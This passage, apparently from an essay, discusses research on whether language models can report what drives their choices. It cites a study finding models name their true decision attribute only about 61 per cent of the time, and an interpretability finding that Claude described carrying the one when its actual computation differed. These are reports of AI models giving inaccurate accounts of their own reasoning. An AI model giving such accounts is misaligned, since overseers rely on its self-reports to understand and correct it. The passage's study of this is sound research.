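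Across four model families and three subjects, the predictions matched 80.4 per cent of the choices. Models named the attribute estimated to drive their choices only 61 per cent of the time, ranging from 37 to 85 per cent depending on the model and subject. They hardly ever named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, so they weren't naming attributes at random. Freedman and Toni conclude that models have stable priorities but limited ability to report them.

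Some of the mismatches may be mistakes in the estimate, which Freedman and Toni treat as a reconstruction of what drove the choice, not as the truth about it. But the Anthropic researchers found a similar mismatch when they traced how Claude added 36 and 59. Claude combined an approximate total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

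People make this kind of mistake too. In Siegel's example, a customer at a post office can't say which of the clerk's gestures made her think he was kind, but Siegel holds that she still inferred it. If Siegel is right, a model that gives a wrong account of its addition may still have reasoned. Its account is a separate statement, which can be false even when the sum is correct.
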